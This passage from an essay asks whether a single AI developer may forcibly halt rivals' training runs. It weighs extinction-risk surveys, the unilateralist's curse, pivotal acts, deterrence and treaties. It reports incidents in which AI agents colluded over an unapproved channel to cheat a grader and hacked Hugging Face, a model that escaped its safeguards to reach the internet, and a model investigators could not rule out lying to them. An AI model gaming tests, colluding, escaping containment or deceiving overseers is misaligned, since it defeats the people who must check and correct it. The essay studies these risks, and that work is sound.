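In an article that Parry discusses, Buchanan proposes that interveners might impose a cease-fire without consent, find out what people want once they can speak freely, and go further only with their consent. Harbour could similarly stop the runs and then ask whether to keep them stopped. Parry worries that by the time an intervener is able to ask, it may already have achieved its aim. That seems less likely here, because Harbour's rivals could restart their runs on Monday. But nobody can consult eight billion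 people in a weekend, so Harbour would have to extend the halt, and it would also decide how long the consultation should take.

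## Is the danger grave and certain enough for a rescue?

All these arguments about refusal assume that the race is dangerous. Beth can see that Amy is having a seizure, and any doctor would confirm that Amy will die unless she gets to hospital. Nobody can see an AI catastrophe coming like this, and researchers' estimates of its probability range from almost zero to certainty. A steward has to claim that the race puts everybody in serious danger. People may doubt this because they think the danger is small or that nobody knows how large it is.

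### Amy's chances

Suppose instead that Amy has symptoms that kill one person in five without treatment. Beth may surely still take the car, since Cathy only loses the use of it for an afternoon. Now suppose the symptoms kill one person in a hundred. Many people would still let Beth borrow the car if Cathy wasn't using it. But if Beth had to smash a window to get in, or if Cathy needed the car to reach a job interview, they might hesitate, and much more than they would if the chance of death were one in five.

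So as the probability falls, Beth may take less from Cathy, but her permission doesn't end at any particular figure. Likewise, the harm from the rescue Yudkowsky would accept looked reasonable if doom was nearly certain, but not if the danger was 20%. A steward who delayed a few training runs by a week could act on a smaller risk than one whose plan might start a war.

It also matters how much of the danger the rescue would remove. If the hospital could only reduce Amy's chance of dying from 20% to 19%, Beth would be taking the car for the sake of one percentage point. In the invented table of two developers, ending the race removes 18 of the 20 percentage points of risk, which makes the steward's case look very strong.

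A figure like 20% describes what Beth can know. Without treatment, Amy will either die or recover. We have to distinguish what would really happen to Amy, what Beth believes, and what the evidence supports. The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished senses of "wrong" along these lines, and the same act can be wrong in one sense but not in another.

Suppose Beth takes the car because a fortune-teller told her that Amy is dying, though Amy looks perfectly well. Beth is sincere, but if sincerity were enough to justify taking the car, anyone with a vivid fear could take other people's property. Even if Amy really is dying, Beth has saved her by luck, and Cathy can be glad that Amy survived and still hope that Beth stops acting on what fortune-tellers say. Now suppose that Amy is an actor rehearsing a seizure well enough to fool a doctor. She is in no danger, but few people would blame Beth for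 taking the car, although Beth might owe Cathy the cost of the petrol.

A rescuer has to decide before she knows how things will turn out, so the evidence is her best guide. If she wants others to accept her decision, they must be able to check the evidence too. Cathy can check by ringing the hospital the next day, but Harbour's rivals might have only Harbour's own account of the danger, and Harbour profits if people believe it.

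Sometimes a rescuer can get better evidence by waiting. If a nurse next door could tell within two minutes whether Amy is in danger, Beth should fetch the nurse, unless Amy might die in those two minutes. The reason to check before taking anything is stronger when the danger is less likely.

### What researchers think the odds are

The best-known figures for AI come from surveys by AI Impacts, a research organisation, which carried out the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them.

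When asked for the probability that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", respondents gave a median answer of 10% and an average of 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in the 2023 round the median was 5% and the average 16.2%.

If Harbour cites the 10% to justify its weekend, it relies on a question that sets no deadline, so a respondent who expects a catastrophe in two hundred years could give the same answer as one who expects it next year. The question also covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their own affairs. Most importantly for a steward, it is about AI in general, not the race. If most of the risk would remain even with careful developers, ending the race would remove only a small part of it. But a reader commenting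 on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* suspects that some optimists expect governments to restrict AI. Those respondents would presumably give a higher figure for a race that nobody stops.

Answers to such questions can depend heavily on the wording. Portfolio reports that respondents gave even odds of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date for even odds was 2098. The survey team can't fully explain the 56-year gap. Answers to the extinction question seem less sensitive to wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports that in 2023 the group randomly assigned people to three versions of the question, and the median answer to each was 5% or 10%.

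The disagreement among researchers is a bigger problem for a steward than the wording. Hanania, a commentator, points out that a quarter of the respondents in the latest round put the risk at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. One of his readers replied that 2% and 17% call for very similar policies, because both are far too high and we should try to reduce them. That seems right for funding safety research but less convincing for using force. If Harbour's plan had a 2% chance of causing the same catastrophe because its own AI went wrong, a quarter of the researchers would have to think the rescue more dangerous than the threat it was meant to prevent.

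People inside the AI companies often give higher figures. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Williams's figure is the closest to what Harbour needs because it assumes nobody stops the race, but it is one man's estimate. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable. He added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

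The 10% figure is an estimate, though it is repeated so often that it can look like a measurement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) reports that 241 AI language models, when asked the survey question, also gave a median answer of 10%. But these models learn from human writing, which probably includes reports of earlier surveys, so their agreement adds little independent evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, cites the 2023 round of the same survey. Harbour should therefore be careful not to count one piece of evidence several times.

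Other surveys define their outcomes more firmly but cover smaller disasters. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, assuming AI advances rapidly by 2030. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts, who judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to have catastrophic results between 2025 and 2030 if things went on as usual. But the survey counted a financial loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, and preventing a loss of that size could not by itself justify Harbour's ban, whatever "peril" means.

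Researchers who fear a catastrophe may still not want anyone to stop the race. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% of respondents said a slower pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% said a faster one and 29% said the current one. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys used different questions, so they don't establish a trend. Someone who wants a slowdown may well want an elected government to impose it.

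### An attack and a forecast

A real incident may persuade people more than a survey. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, was testing AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. It gave them cybersecurity problems, some of which were impossible to solve, and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), around 1,200 agents worked together to cheat and tried to trick the grading system. In doing so they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents coordinated the attack. They used a shared message board that nobody had approved, and the attack lasted several days, according to *Brief independent investigation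 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities.

The attack shows that a leading developer can lose control of a large group of its own agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents at several companies in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

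But the agents were trying to pass a test, and breaking into a company's computers is a long way from killing everyone. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's account, thinks the gap is smaller than it looks. She wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That is an informed impression of how far AI has come, not an estimate of how likely a takeover is. The attack is also weaker evidence about the race than about AI, because a company without rivals might have made the same mistakes.

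Harbour could cite the attack as proof of the danger, but its own plan depends on an AI that breaks into other people's computers all over the world. If OpenAI's agents did this when nobody wanted them to, Harbour's AI might do more than Harbour wants. The attack should therefore make us more worried about Harbour's rescue as well as about the race.

It is also hard to check what happened. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material to review that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacks. They didn't notice it lying, but they weren't confident they would have. METR now wants outside experts to have broad access after serious incidents, including permission to run the models and examine their training data. A steward that wanted others to check its evidence could offer the same access.

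The other important warning of 2026 concerns speed. Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and 19 others wrote it in a personal capacity, and GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises it. Because AI systems can be copied, a company that fully automated its research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands who work on the most advanced AI today. The copies would help build better AI, which would do better research. Hinton and his co-authors call this acceleration an intelligence explosion and think it could compress years of progress into months or less.

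Whether this happens depends on the returns to research, *r*. If *r* is above 1, each improvement in AI speeds up the next one, and if it is below 1, progress slows down again. Dong Jing's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news report on the paper, gives the paper's central estimates as about 1.2 to 1.9, based on the history of three areas of AI research. If research became fully automatic and returns stayed that high, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

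The authors call the evidence preliminary. Past returns might not last, and some research may prove hard to automate. They describe loss of control as a risk of an intelligence explosion and mention extinction as the extreme case, but GovAI's summary gives no probability for either. So the paper gives Harbour little help in judging how likely the catastrophe is.

A warning quoted in Stan (2026), *The window for action may close*, bears on whether Harbour can wait: "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close". If that is right, there may be no time to fetch the nurse. But the source Stan quotes asks governments to act, for example by putting auditors inside AI companies and preparing ways to shut down dangerous experiments. It also warns that even the prospect of one side gaining a decisive lead could provoke an international conflict. Harbour's year-long lead could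 provoke such a conflict, which would be part of the harm done by its rescue.

### Risking everything

Not knowing the odds might itself be a reason to stop. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when the bridge ahead begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström thinks AI companies have even more reason for restraint than the driver, because nobody knows the probability of disaster, eight billion lives are at stake, and the companies, unlike the driver, haven't asked permission.

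Häggström is arguing about developers, but a steward could use his example. If the driver goes for the jump anyway, you may surely pull the handbrake, even though the chance of a crash is only 1% and he will be angry. This is like taking the unused car when Amy probably isn't dying, because the force does so little harm. But if pulling the handbrake might send the taxi into the canal, you need to know the odds much better before you pull it.

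Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers, who should convincingly show that the risk is small before they release a model. This is a good rule for anyone who wants to do something dangerous to others, and an inspector could refuse a licence to any developer who failed to meet it. But Harbour's rescue would also be dangerous to others, so the same rule requires Harbour to show that the rescue is safe, even if its rivals haven't proved their own safety.

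He also recalls that before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists investigated whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought this very unlikely, but their report recommended further work, and the test went ahead. We now know that it couldn't have happened. Somebody who had blown up the test site to prevent it would have acted on a worry that competent people took seriously, but wouldn't have rescued anyone.

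The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that everybody has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept in return for continued AI development. His own is 2%. Häggström doesn't give his, but he thinks the present risk is in double digits, far above what he would accept. In a poll for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most national security experts thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of global AI leadership.

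A risk can be too high to accept without being high enough to justify a stranger's use of force. If a restaurant has a one in a thousand chance of poisoning each customer, an inspector should close it, but a passer-by may not burn it down. In an argument similar to the one for closing the restaurant, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) claim in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law obliges states to reduce the threat of extinction from AI even though scientists disagree about its probability. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delay when the harm may be irreversible. But force can cause irreversible harm too, so someone in Harbour's position could cite the principle both for acting and for holding back.

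Häggström points out that under a threshold like Aaronson's, if a 2% risk is acceptable for one new model, it would presumably be acceptable for the next one as well. After 35 such models, the chance that humanity had survived them all would be about 49%. A steward has the opposite problem, because it might judge each training run separately and never find one dangerous enough to stop. It should therefore consider the race as a whole, much as Wellman judges taxation as a uniform policy.

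A one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, so almost any risk to everyone can look like an emergency. Häggström takes such figures seriously but won't treat them as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous losses. A steward also has reason for caution because, for each person, a one in a million risk is roughly that of driving a couple of hundred miles, which nobody calls serious peril. If expected deaths were enough to justify force, she could always justify it by finding some remote danger. But most researchers' estimates of the risk from AI are far higher than one in a million, so the objection helps only those who think the danger is negligible.

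### Five would-be rescuers

When several people could each carry out a rescue, the one who acts may be the one who has made the biggest mistake. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the Earth by spraying particles into the air. Nineteen decide that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, and the result affects everyone.

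Suppose that five companies could each do what Harbour does, and that the danger is too small to justify it. Each company judges the evidence honestly and independently, but has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it must act. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is about a 41% chance that at least one of them carries out an unjustified rescue.

The curse could arise even if all five companies were run by good people who each wanted what is best for everyone, so it doesn't depend on the bias that Scott Alexander asked about.

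The calculation assumes that the companies make their mistakes independently. If they all trusted the same forecasts, they would tend to be wrong together, and the 41% would fall towards 10%. But their agreement would then also be weaker evidence that they were right.

To lift the curse, Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone. They suggest that the companies could share their evidence and reasons before any of them acts. If they can't talk, each could consider what the others' choice not to act implies about its own judgment. Or they could all agree to defer to a majority or to an existing institution, even when they privately think it is wrong.

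If three of the five had to agree before any of them acted, the chance of an unnecessary rescue would fall from 41% to under 1%. But the rule would also prevent some necessary rescues. Suppose the danger is real and each company has a 70% chance of recognising it. The chance of a rescue is then 99.8% if any one of them may act, and 84% if three have to agree.

A defender of the lone steward therefore has an answer to the curse. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that everyone will die without a rescue, and that any rescue would work. With these invented numbers, letting any one company act is the better rule if missing a necessary rescue is more than about 22 times as bad as carrying out an unnecessary one. Extinction would kill eight billion people, so the rule would be worse only if an unnecessary rescue killed more than about 360 million people on average. Wrongly stopping training runs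 for a weekend would do far less harm than that, but a rescue that led to nuclear war might come close.

The answer assumes that the rescue works and that we only want the best overall result. On Wellman's principle, the best overall result isn't enough to justify coercion, as the case of Cathy's arm showed. Harbour can also usually reduce the chance of a mistake without waiting for a majority of its competitors, who may be slow to see the danger because they have a fortune to gain from racing. It could show its evidence to a few people who neither build AI nor want to police it. If they looked carefully and were unconvinced, Harbour would have good reason to wonder whether it was in the same position as the country with the particles.

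## Does ending the race require one body that coerces?

Harbour would not be justified in disabling its rivals' training runs if gentler means would end the race, however grave the danger. The claim that no gentler means would work conflates whether anyone has to force the developers to stop with whether an unappointed party has to do it.

Suppose Cathy is standing beside her car and refuses to lend it, and a police officer who can legally commandeer vehicles is across the street. Somebody has to take the car against Cathy's will to save Amy's life, but it doesn't have to be Beth. If Beth grabs the keys without calling the officer over, she can't say she had no choice.

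The necessity condition, read literally, doesn't favour the officer, because he would use as much force on Cathy as Beth would. But Cathy can complain to his superiors or sue, and a town where officers commandeer cars is safer than one where everybody does it on their own judgment. Wellman should agree, given his objections to private protection agencies. Harbour therefore has to show that the developers won't stop unless somebody makes them, and that no government or treaty will make them stop in time.

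### What planning to use force does to the race

Critch thinks planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone carries it out. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* he imagines an institution that intends to use AGI to shut down every other AGI project. It might hack into competitors' computers and destroy their data, send tiny robots to wreck their hardware, or demonstrate a frightening weapon and then bargain.

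Such an institution has to hire people who can tolerate being hostile to the rest of the world. Critch predicts that other organisations won't want to work with them. As the team grows, new staff with ordinary opinions will look like they might betray the plan, so its members will start to distrust one another. If the team acquires a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can defend themselves, and may act rashly.

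The rivals will also find out about the plan, because staff change jobs. A company that expects a competitor to invade its data centres has reason to fear for its staff and property. Critch expects this fear to make everyone more desperate to win and more willing to take risks, so the plan would worsen the race it is supposed to end.

If he is right, Harbour can't always cite its rivals' refusal to cooperate as proof that force is necessary, because its own willingness to use force may have caused that refusal. Suppose Beth has told her neighbours for years that she will take their cars whenever she thinks it right, and they have started hiding their keys. She can hardly cite the hidden keys to justify smashing a car window.

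Critch is predicting how people would behave, not reporting on an institution that tried this. His predictions also apply less to the rescuer Scott Alexander had in mind, who never planned to stop the other projects but discovers that she can. But a company is unlikely to build a system like Harbour's by accident.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to forcibly destroy AI hardware in an emergency, for example if an AI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building AGI unsafely. He would prefer devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse to explosives. He objects to AGI developers planning to build and use such devices themselves, when they could bring in outsiders by showing them evidence.

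### Whether one rescuer is likelier to succeed

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, replied to Critch on LessWrong that the world has still not banned gain-of-function research, despite having plenty of ideas for regulating it and plenty of frightening demonstrations. He expected AI to be harder to regulate, because everybody knows what a plague looks like and nobody stands to make a fortune from gain-of-function research. He concluded that a group trying to stop the race alone is several orders of magnitude likelier to succeed than one trying to get all the major governments to do it together, even after allowing for how others would react to the plan.

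The claim that going alone is at least a hundred times likelier to work implies that the governments' chance of success is at most 1%, because no chance can exceed 100%. If Harbour's chance is one in ten, the governments' chance is at most one in a thousand. Wentworth's example is a reason to be pessimistic about governments, but one failure to ban something doesn't support a figure that low.

Critch answered that Wentworth was judging the act without considering what people do while they prepare for it. Wentworth replied that Critch had only listed problems with going alone, without showing that they were worse than the problems of persuading every major government. This objection is fair if we are deciding which plan to support. But under the samaritan principle the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to use force, so Harbour has to show that governments probably won't succeed, even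 if Critch can't show that they probably will.

The commenter who expected every government to treat such a company as an enemy doubted that going alone was easier, because persuading those governments at the start might be no harder than overcoming them later. A reader of the same post on the Effective Altruism Forum described a trade-off in which someone with unlimited technical ability needs no political ability, and vice versa. He thought any realistic plan would need some of both.

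Another reader asked why the leading project couldn't just protect people. It could distribute vaccines if somebody released a virus, for example, and shut down an AI only if it tried to harm a great many people. This would restrict its rivals much less than a ban on training would. But it would help little if attack is much easier than defence, or if the first attack kills everyone.

#### Hidden force

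Yudkowsky makes a different objection. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch argued that a change spread over many institutions and states is safer because it can happen piecemeal, without transforming the whole world at once. One outcome he described was a much more secure internet, protected by a network of devices that send out electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. In the comments, Yudkowsky asked who would run this network, how they would watch every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" in order "to be frank about these things being scary".

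Yudkowsky is right that the network is coercive, and that a proposal can sound gentle because it is vague. But this shows only that somebody has to use force. A tax inspector and a mugger both use threats to get money, but admitting this doesn't show that a mugger would do just as well. Yudkowsky might say that a network able to police every computer on Earth would amount to a dictatorship, whoever had approved it. If it would, that is a reason to fear Harbour's ban too.

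One of Critch's critics pointed out that "safer" can mean less likely to cause a disaster or less likely to be followed by one. When the FDA blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, it prevented any harm from faulty tests, but the lack of testing did far more harm. In the same way, requiring the most careful AI developer to wait for approval might make that developer less likely to cause a catastrophe but more likely to lose the race to a careless one. The critic compared a pivotal act to a specific key for a specific lock, and thought that most of humanity's hope lies in somebody carrying one out.

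Another participant put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at 2% to 5%. He thought people disagreed mainly because some expect AI to develop gradually and others expect sudden leaps. Gradual progress gives a series of small measures time to work, but if one leap puts a developer out of reach, there may be only one chance to stop that developer.

### Whether the developers have to be forced

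Coercion is unnecessary, no matter who uses it, if the developers would be better off stopping. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is in no country's interest. They first score the outcomes so that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and then revise the scores.

| Your score | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | 3 | 0 |
| **You race** | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |

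They lower the score for a race between both sides from 2 to 1 because a hurried race raises several risks of catastrophe. A badly designed AGI could seize power, but a small group could also use an obedient one to dominate everyone else, and a country that feared this might start a war to prevent it. AI might also help countries find one another's nuclear submarines and missiles. A country that expects to lose its missiles in a surprise attack has a reason to launch them early. Making AGI obedient would deal with only some of these dangers.

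Racing also makes safety research less useful. Many tests are meant to detect when a system has become dangerous, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that knowing this is of little use to a developer who can't stop.

They lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the country that builds AGI first may not gain the expected decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate the world. It might need to be far ahead to gain one, and a losing rival can steal its model or sabotage its data centres.

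On the revised scores, a country that is certain its rival will hold back gains nothing by racing. But if there is any chance the rival will race, racing still scores better on average, because racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0 when the rival races. The argument for restraint therefore depends on the further claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race.

Suppose the rival has a 40% chance of racing if you hold back. Holding back then scores 1.8 on average. If your racing raises the rival's chance to 70%, racing averages 1.6, so you should hold back. If it raises the chance only to 50%, racing averages 2, so you should race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against giving much weight to the particular numbers, but any similar set of scores will have some such threshold. They take no view on what a country should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless.

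They thought in 2025 that there was no race to AGI yet, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved freely between companies and countries. If that was right, a country that declared a race could have started one. By July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories might be mistaken about other countries, but they are in a good position to know the pressure on their own employers.

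### Rivals who threaten one another

Even if somebody has to coerce the developers, it needn't be one body. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors have proposed that the major powers deter one another through "mutual assured AI malfunction", on the model of nuclear deterrence. A country would not try to build a superintelligence if it expected its rivals to sabotage the project secretly, attack its computers openly, or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres.

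Nobody has authorised the threats, since the engineers in one country never gave another country's air force authority over them. But no single steward would control everyone else, so someone who fears Harbour's power might prefer this arrangement.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence deserves study but doubt it could last. Bombing data centres doesn't stop researchers from developing more efficient methods or better chips, and eventually a developer might not need a big data centre. Developers will also improve their defences against hacking. If sabotage stops working, only missiles are left, and a government that wrongly suspected a rival of hiding a project might fire them and start a nuclear war. Deterrence also requires everybody to know about the threat and believe it, and somebody may not have heard about it.

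They don't claim to know whether deterrence is more likely than an unrestrained race to end in nuclear war. They are also unsure how deterrence would affect AI safety. It could give researchers more time, but each side would want AI systems trained to overpower an enemy, and these might be harder to control.

Rivals who deter each other are like Wellman's neighbours, who stay armed because everyone else is. Deterrence may keep them from attacking for a while, but each still judges for itself whether another has broken the rules. Deterrence would also be dangerous for Harbour, because a company a year ahead of everyone, with the means to disable its rivals' systems, is the kind of project the threat is meant to stop.

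### Force that somebody has authorised

A treaty could set common rules for the threats. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish verification, which means checking whether members keep the agreement, from enforcement, which means penalizing those who break it. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but say that concrete ideas for enforcing an AI agreement are scarce. They cite the Cold War to show that rivals can agree on something important.

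A full draft of such a treaty appeared in November 2025. It would delay superintelligence until developers could build it safely. The treaty would limit and monitor AI development and allow members to take "protective actions" to stop dangerous projects. Its drafters concede that the world would lose some useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also concede that inspections might leak secrets and that the treaty would create some openings for authoritarian rule, but they think the risks of racing are worse.

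Protective action against a country that had signed would be authorised coercion, because its government would have accepted the rules and the penalty in advance. The country's engineers may not have agreed to anything, and Simmons would say that their government can't agree for them. But they could at least complain to their government and appeal to courts, which they couldn't do against Harbour.

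If the members used force against a country that had never signed, their position would be much closer to Harbour's, and they too would need a samaritan justification. The treaty still reduces the number of people who have to be coerced without authorisation. Several governments would also have to agree before acting, so one government's mistake would be less likely to start an unnecessary rescue.

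It matters which governments these are. In an article on the limits of a coalition of democracies, the Toda Peace Institute argues that the power to restrict the most dangerous systems should belong to a body whose legitimacy extends beyond any one coalition. It wants the United Nations to work with regional organisations and independent assessors, and the countries most exposed to biological and computer attacks to have a central role in setting the standards. A wider body would have a better claim to act for the people outside the race, but it would probably take longer to set up, and Harbour would cite the delay as a reason for acting first.

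Companies could also do more by agreement, but cooperation between competitors can be illegal. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern within the leading laboratories that working together would attract antitrust regulators' attention. A government could remove this obstacle without threatening anyone by telling the companies what they may agree to. If Harbour's rivals are holding back partly because they fear prosecution, their failure to agree is poor evidence that only force will stop them.

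### What companies and governments did in 2026

The events of 2026 give some idea of whether evidence can bring in outsiders, as Critch hoped. In July, the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* said that the world lacked the tools for slowing AI development. The attack on Hugging Face followed. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the attack and AI's growing ability to help build its successors had convinced him that developers must slow down.

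He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace.

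Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one of them got round its safeguards and gained access to the internet. OpenAI said it lost ground to competitors because of the pause. Nobody had forced it to stop, so the pause is a counterexample to the claim that a leading developer will never stop voluntarily. But OpenAI stopped because its own model had frightened it, and a rival without such a scare might have carried on.

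Governments also took limited action. Amodei says the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to his own across the industry. In September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and begin a regular dialogue about AI. The two presidents were due to meet again in November. Before that meeting, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quoted Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, calling an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

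On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It also said that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with new safeguards required at each level. But Business Standard notes that there is no agreed measure of when an AI has become too capable, and that Anthropic's waiting period is an experiment by one company. Laws in California, New York and the European Union require things like testing or incident reports, but don't limit how fast models may improve themselves.

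#### Amodei's answer to the two questions

In his new essay, Amodei asked for a law because a single company that doesn't comply could put the public in danger, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The law would let regulators block a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's proposal, which leaves open both the government's role and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

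Amodei, who heads a leading developer, now thinks somebody has to make the developers comply, and he wants an elected government to do it. Both points would matter to a steward, but the law he wants would slow the race rather than end it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely.

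The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, interprets the worry about authoritarian states as a worry that America would pause while China carries on. He thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows and that there are ways to manage the risk. He would like Amodei to say whether he would want a pause that included everybody. Mowshowitz also reports that the evaluators now working inside the companies have not received the full access they were promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets. If that is so, even the easiest step is proving hard to carry out.

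Others think the proposals are far too weak. Häggström (2026) had compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that he should have said 85. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

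This record fits neither side of the LessWrong argument very well. Wentworth expected demonstrations to achieve almost nothing, but within months of an alarming incident there were pauses, talks between rival powers and a detailed proposal for a law. At the start of December, however, no treaty or law could stop dangerous training runs in every country, and the two leading companies had slowed down only as much as they chose.

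### How unlikely the alternatives must be

Beth doesn't need to be certain that no taxi will come before she takes the car. But if Amy has an hour to live, the hospital is ten minutes away, and a taxi may come within five minutes, Beth should wait for it. She should wait however much she doubts it will come, because she can still take the car if it doesn't. When trying the gentler method does almost no harm, its chance of success hardly matters.

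Harbour is about a year ahead of its rivals. While its lead is safe, it can show governments what its system can do, push for a law, help draft a treaty, and still act later. But if a rival is about to build something dangerous, waiting may mean losing the chance to act, as it would if Amy had only 15 minutes left.

In that case Harbour has to compare probabilities. In the invented table, ending the race lowers the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 2%. Let *p* be the chance that governments will end the race in time, and *s* the chance that Harbour's plan would end it. Let *h* be the percentage points of risk that the plan itself adds, for example by provoking a war. If Harbour waits, the chance of catastrophe is 20 − 18*p* percent. If it acts, the chance is 20 − 18*s* + *h* percent. Acting therefore leaves people safer only if *p* is less than *s* − *h*/18.

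Suppose that Harbour's plan has a 90% chance of working. If it adds 9 points of risk, acting is safer only when the governments' chance of success is below 40%. If it adds 16.2 points, acting is no safer than letting the race go on, even when governments have no chance at all. So to justify acting, Harbour needs both a low opinion of governments and good reason to think that its plan would work without starting something worse.

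Somebody like Yudkowsky would arrive at a very different threshold. If the race had a 95% chance of killing everyone, and the plan still added 9 points of risk, acting would be safer whenever governments had less than about an 80% chance of success. A company could then seize control of AI development even when a treaty was more likely than not to work.

Few people would call force necessary in that situation, and the samaritan principle doesn't require us to. Wellman doesn't think Beth may take Cathy's arm, even though the result would be better overall, so a slightly better chance of rescue can't justify whatever the rescuer does. The more Harbour takes, the more hopeless the alternatives have to be. The likelihood that a law will come too late might be enough to justify the weekend. For a ban with no fixed end, Harbour would need strong evidence that no government or group of governments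 could do the job, and it would need to keep checking.

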